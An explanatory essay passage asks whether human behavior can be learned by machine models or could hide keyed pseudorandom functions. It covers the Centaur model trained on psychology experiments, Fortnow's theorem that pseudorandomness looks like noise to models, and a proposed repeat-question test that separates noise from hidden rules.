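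That claim therefore has to rest on tests of the systems themselves. Van Rooij and colleagues cite several studies in which models behaved unlike people, which is good evidence about those models. But they also say that anyone who finds an AI very humanlike has not tested it critically enough, which would dismiss any success in advance. Their own inequality is a fairer standard. Language models clearly meet it for short exchanges, since a current model's reply is usually sensible and a random 20-character string almost never is.

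Guerzhoy, who classifies arguments of this kind, credits van Rooij and colleagues with stating theirs precisely enough for others to find the flaw. He also thinks that if anyone ever builds a system with human-level language, they will probably do so before anyone formally proves it possible. In that case, we may learn more about the learnability of behavior from trained models than from theorems.

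### A model trained on psychology experiments

The most direct evidence comes from models that try to predict people's choices. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz and colleagues (2025) wanted one model to cover many kinds of behavior, whereas existing theories usually cover only one. Prospect theory, for example, is an influential account of how people make choices, but not of how they learn, plan or explore.

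Centaur is a version of the language model Llama, trained further on a dataset called Psych-101. The dataset contains transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, in which over 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices, or about 170 each. Each transcript describes the task in ordinary language and records one participant's choices in order. Centaur learns to predict each choice from the instructions and everything that happened before it in the experiment.

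Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on participants whose data they had left out of training. It predicted these participants' choices better than existing cognitive models did. It also generalized to experiments with a new cover story, a changed structure or a topic absent from the training data.

This success shows that much of human behavior in such experiments can be learned with the data and computing power researchers have. If a separate pseudorandom function had determined most of each person's choices, no amount of training would have produced good predictions. Centaur also needed far fewer than the 10¹⁶ examples that the Occam bound requires for a brain. It could draw on what people have in common and on what Llama had already learned from human text.

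Psychology experiments are a favorable case, however, because they usually offer a few options and researchers design them to bring out regularities. A model that predicts which of two slot machines a participant will try next may still fail to predict what the same person says at dinner. And because the test participants were new to Centaur, its success mainly reflects what people share and what each person reveals within a session. It is weaker evidence about lasting individual traits, and a key like Alice's would be such a trait.

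Van Rooij and Guest object to treating such models as theories of the mind. Radboud University quotes their comparison with tide tables, which people used to predict the tides long before they understood what caused them. This is a reasonable objection to the claim that a predictive model explains thinking, but learnability requires only prediction, and the tides are a physical process that people learned to predict.

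### Why hidden pseudorandomness looks like noise

Even the best model of human choices makes mistakes. Fortnow (2026), in *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?*, proves a theorem that explains why these errors alone cannot reveal whether people use anything like a pseudorandom function, even as models improve.

Fortnow treats a trained model as a probability distribution μ over strings, where a small circuit can compute the probability μ(x) of any string x. The goal of training is to minimize the average of log₂(1/μ(x)), the number of bits needed to encode the data using the model. Fortnow proves that if the data are n-bit outputs of a pseudorandom generator with fresh random seeds, the best model of this kind is almost exactly the uniform distribution, which treats every bit as a fair coin toss.

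The reasoning takes three steps.

1. The uniform distribution needs n bits for every string, so the best model needs at most n bits on average for the generator's outputs.
2. A small circuit can compute how many bits the model needs for a given string. If the average were noticeably different for truly random strings, this circuit would help to distinguish them from the generator's outputs. So the best model also needs at most about n bits on average for truly random strings.
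3. For truly random strings, any model needs n bits plus its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the uniform distribution. That divergence must therefore be close to zero.

The second step requires that the model give no string an extremely small probability, because otherwise a few enormous values could dominate the average. Fortnow argues that neural networks meet this condition because of softmax, the function that turns their final scores into probabilities.

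If the generator stretches 128-bit seeds into 256-bit strings, each string contains only 128 bits of randomness, but the best feasible model still needs 256 bits to encode it. A researcher who saw only the model's score would conclude that the source was pure noise, although half of the apparent noise follows from a fixed rule.

Fortnow's theorem applies to even the best small model, whether or not training could find it. With a keyed function whose key never changes, by contrast, a small model that contained the key would predict the function perfectly. But no efficient learner can find such a model, so training again produces one that does little better than random guessing.

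Real behavior could combine the two. Suppose Alice makes a series of two-way choices, of which 70 percent follow habits that a model can learn and 30 percent depend on a keyed function. The model gets all of the first group right and half of the second, for a total of 85 percent. If she tossed a coin for the second group instead, the total would be the same. So Centaur's remaining errors, like those in predicting the students' random digits, could come from a keyed function or from chance.

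Fortnow sees the use of probabilities as a strength of machine learning. A model that cannot compute the exact outcome of a complicated process can still estimate how likely each outcome is. Models can therefore be useful for predicting people even if some human behavior is computationally unpredictable, so their success does not show whether such behavior exists.

### Answers that repeat but resist prediction

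Repeating a situation can distinguish noise from a fixed hidden function, so researchers could look for responses that a person repeats reliably but that no model can predict.

For example, an experimenter might ask Alice 1,000 new yes-or-no questions, then ask them all again several weeks later in a different order. At two seconds per answer, both rounds together take a little over an hour. Meanwhile, other researchers train the best models they can on her answers to different questions and use the models to predict her answers to these 1,000.

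How often Alice gives the same answer when asked a question twice sets a lower bound on how predictable her answers are. Suppose she says yes to a question with probability p, independently each time. Her two answers agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Someone who knew p would always guess the likelier answer and be right at least that often. So if Alice repeats 90 percent of her answers, someone who knew her rule completely could predict at least 90 percent of them. If the best model predicts only 60 percent, it has missed something stable that accounts for at least 30 percentage points.

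Several things could be responsible, as these idealized cases show:

| What determines Alice's answers | Agreement between her two answers | Accuracy of the model |
|---|---|---|
| A habit that the model has learned | 100% | 100% |
| A new coin toss each time | 50% | 50% |
| A keyed pseudorandom function | 100% | 50% |
| Random first answers that she remembers | 100% | 50% |
| A learnable rule that the model has missed | 100% | 50% |

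Memory is the easiest of these to deal with. If Alice picks her first answers arbitrarily and then remembers them, she will repeat them without using any hidden function. More questions and longer delays make this less likely.

Personal facts cause a similar problem. Alice will always give the same answer when asked whether her first pet was a dog, but a model may be unable to infer her answer from anything else she has said. As with the one-time pad, the obstacle is missing data. The experimenter should therefore avoid questions about isolated facts and use new questions that Alice has to think about.

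The test can also miss a hidden function. If the function depends on Alice's mood or the time of day, she may answer the same question differently on two occasions, and her answers will look like noise. Recording more of the situation would help, but an experimenter cannot record everything in her brain.

The hardest problem is that a model's failure can look the same whether the model is weak or the data come from a pseudorandom function. Suppose each question has 100 bits, and Alice says yes if an odd number of the bits in some hidden set of 50 are 1. She always gives the same answer to the same question. A model that relies on statistical averages will probably do no better than chance, and researchers might conclude that she has a secret key. But someone who thought of solving linear equations could find the rule from about 110 answers, which would remove the apparent evidence for a key.

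More data and larger models may help tell the two apart. If the gap between repetition and prediction shrinks steadily as the models improve, their weakness caused at least part of it. If the gap stays the same, the cause remains uncertain, because a learner may make no progress on a parity rule until it switches to the right method. Cryptographers face the same uncertainty about their own functions, which may have resisted attack only because no one has found the right method.

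Researchers could at least find out how informative a model's failure to predict someone's answers is by testing the models on people whose rules are known. Some volunteers could answer using the password function of Blocki and colleagues, and others using a simple secret rule, such as a parity of three features of the question. If a model also fails to learn the simple rule, its failure to predict Alice's ordinary answers is very weak evidence that she has a key.
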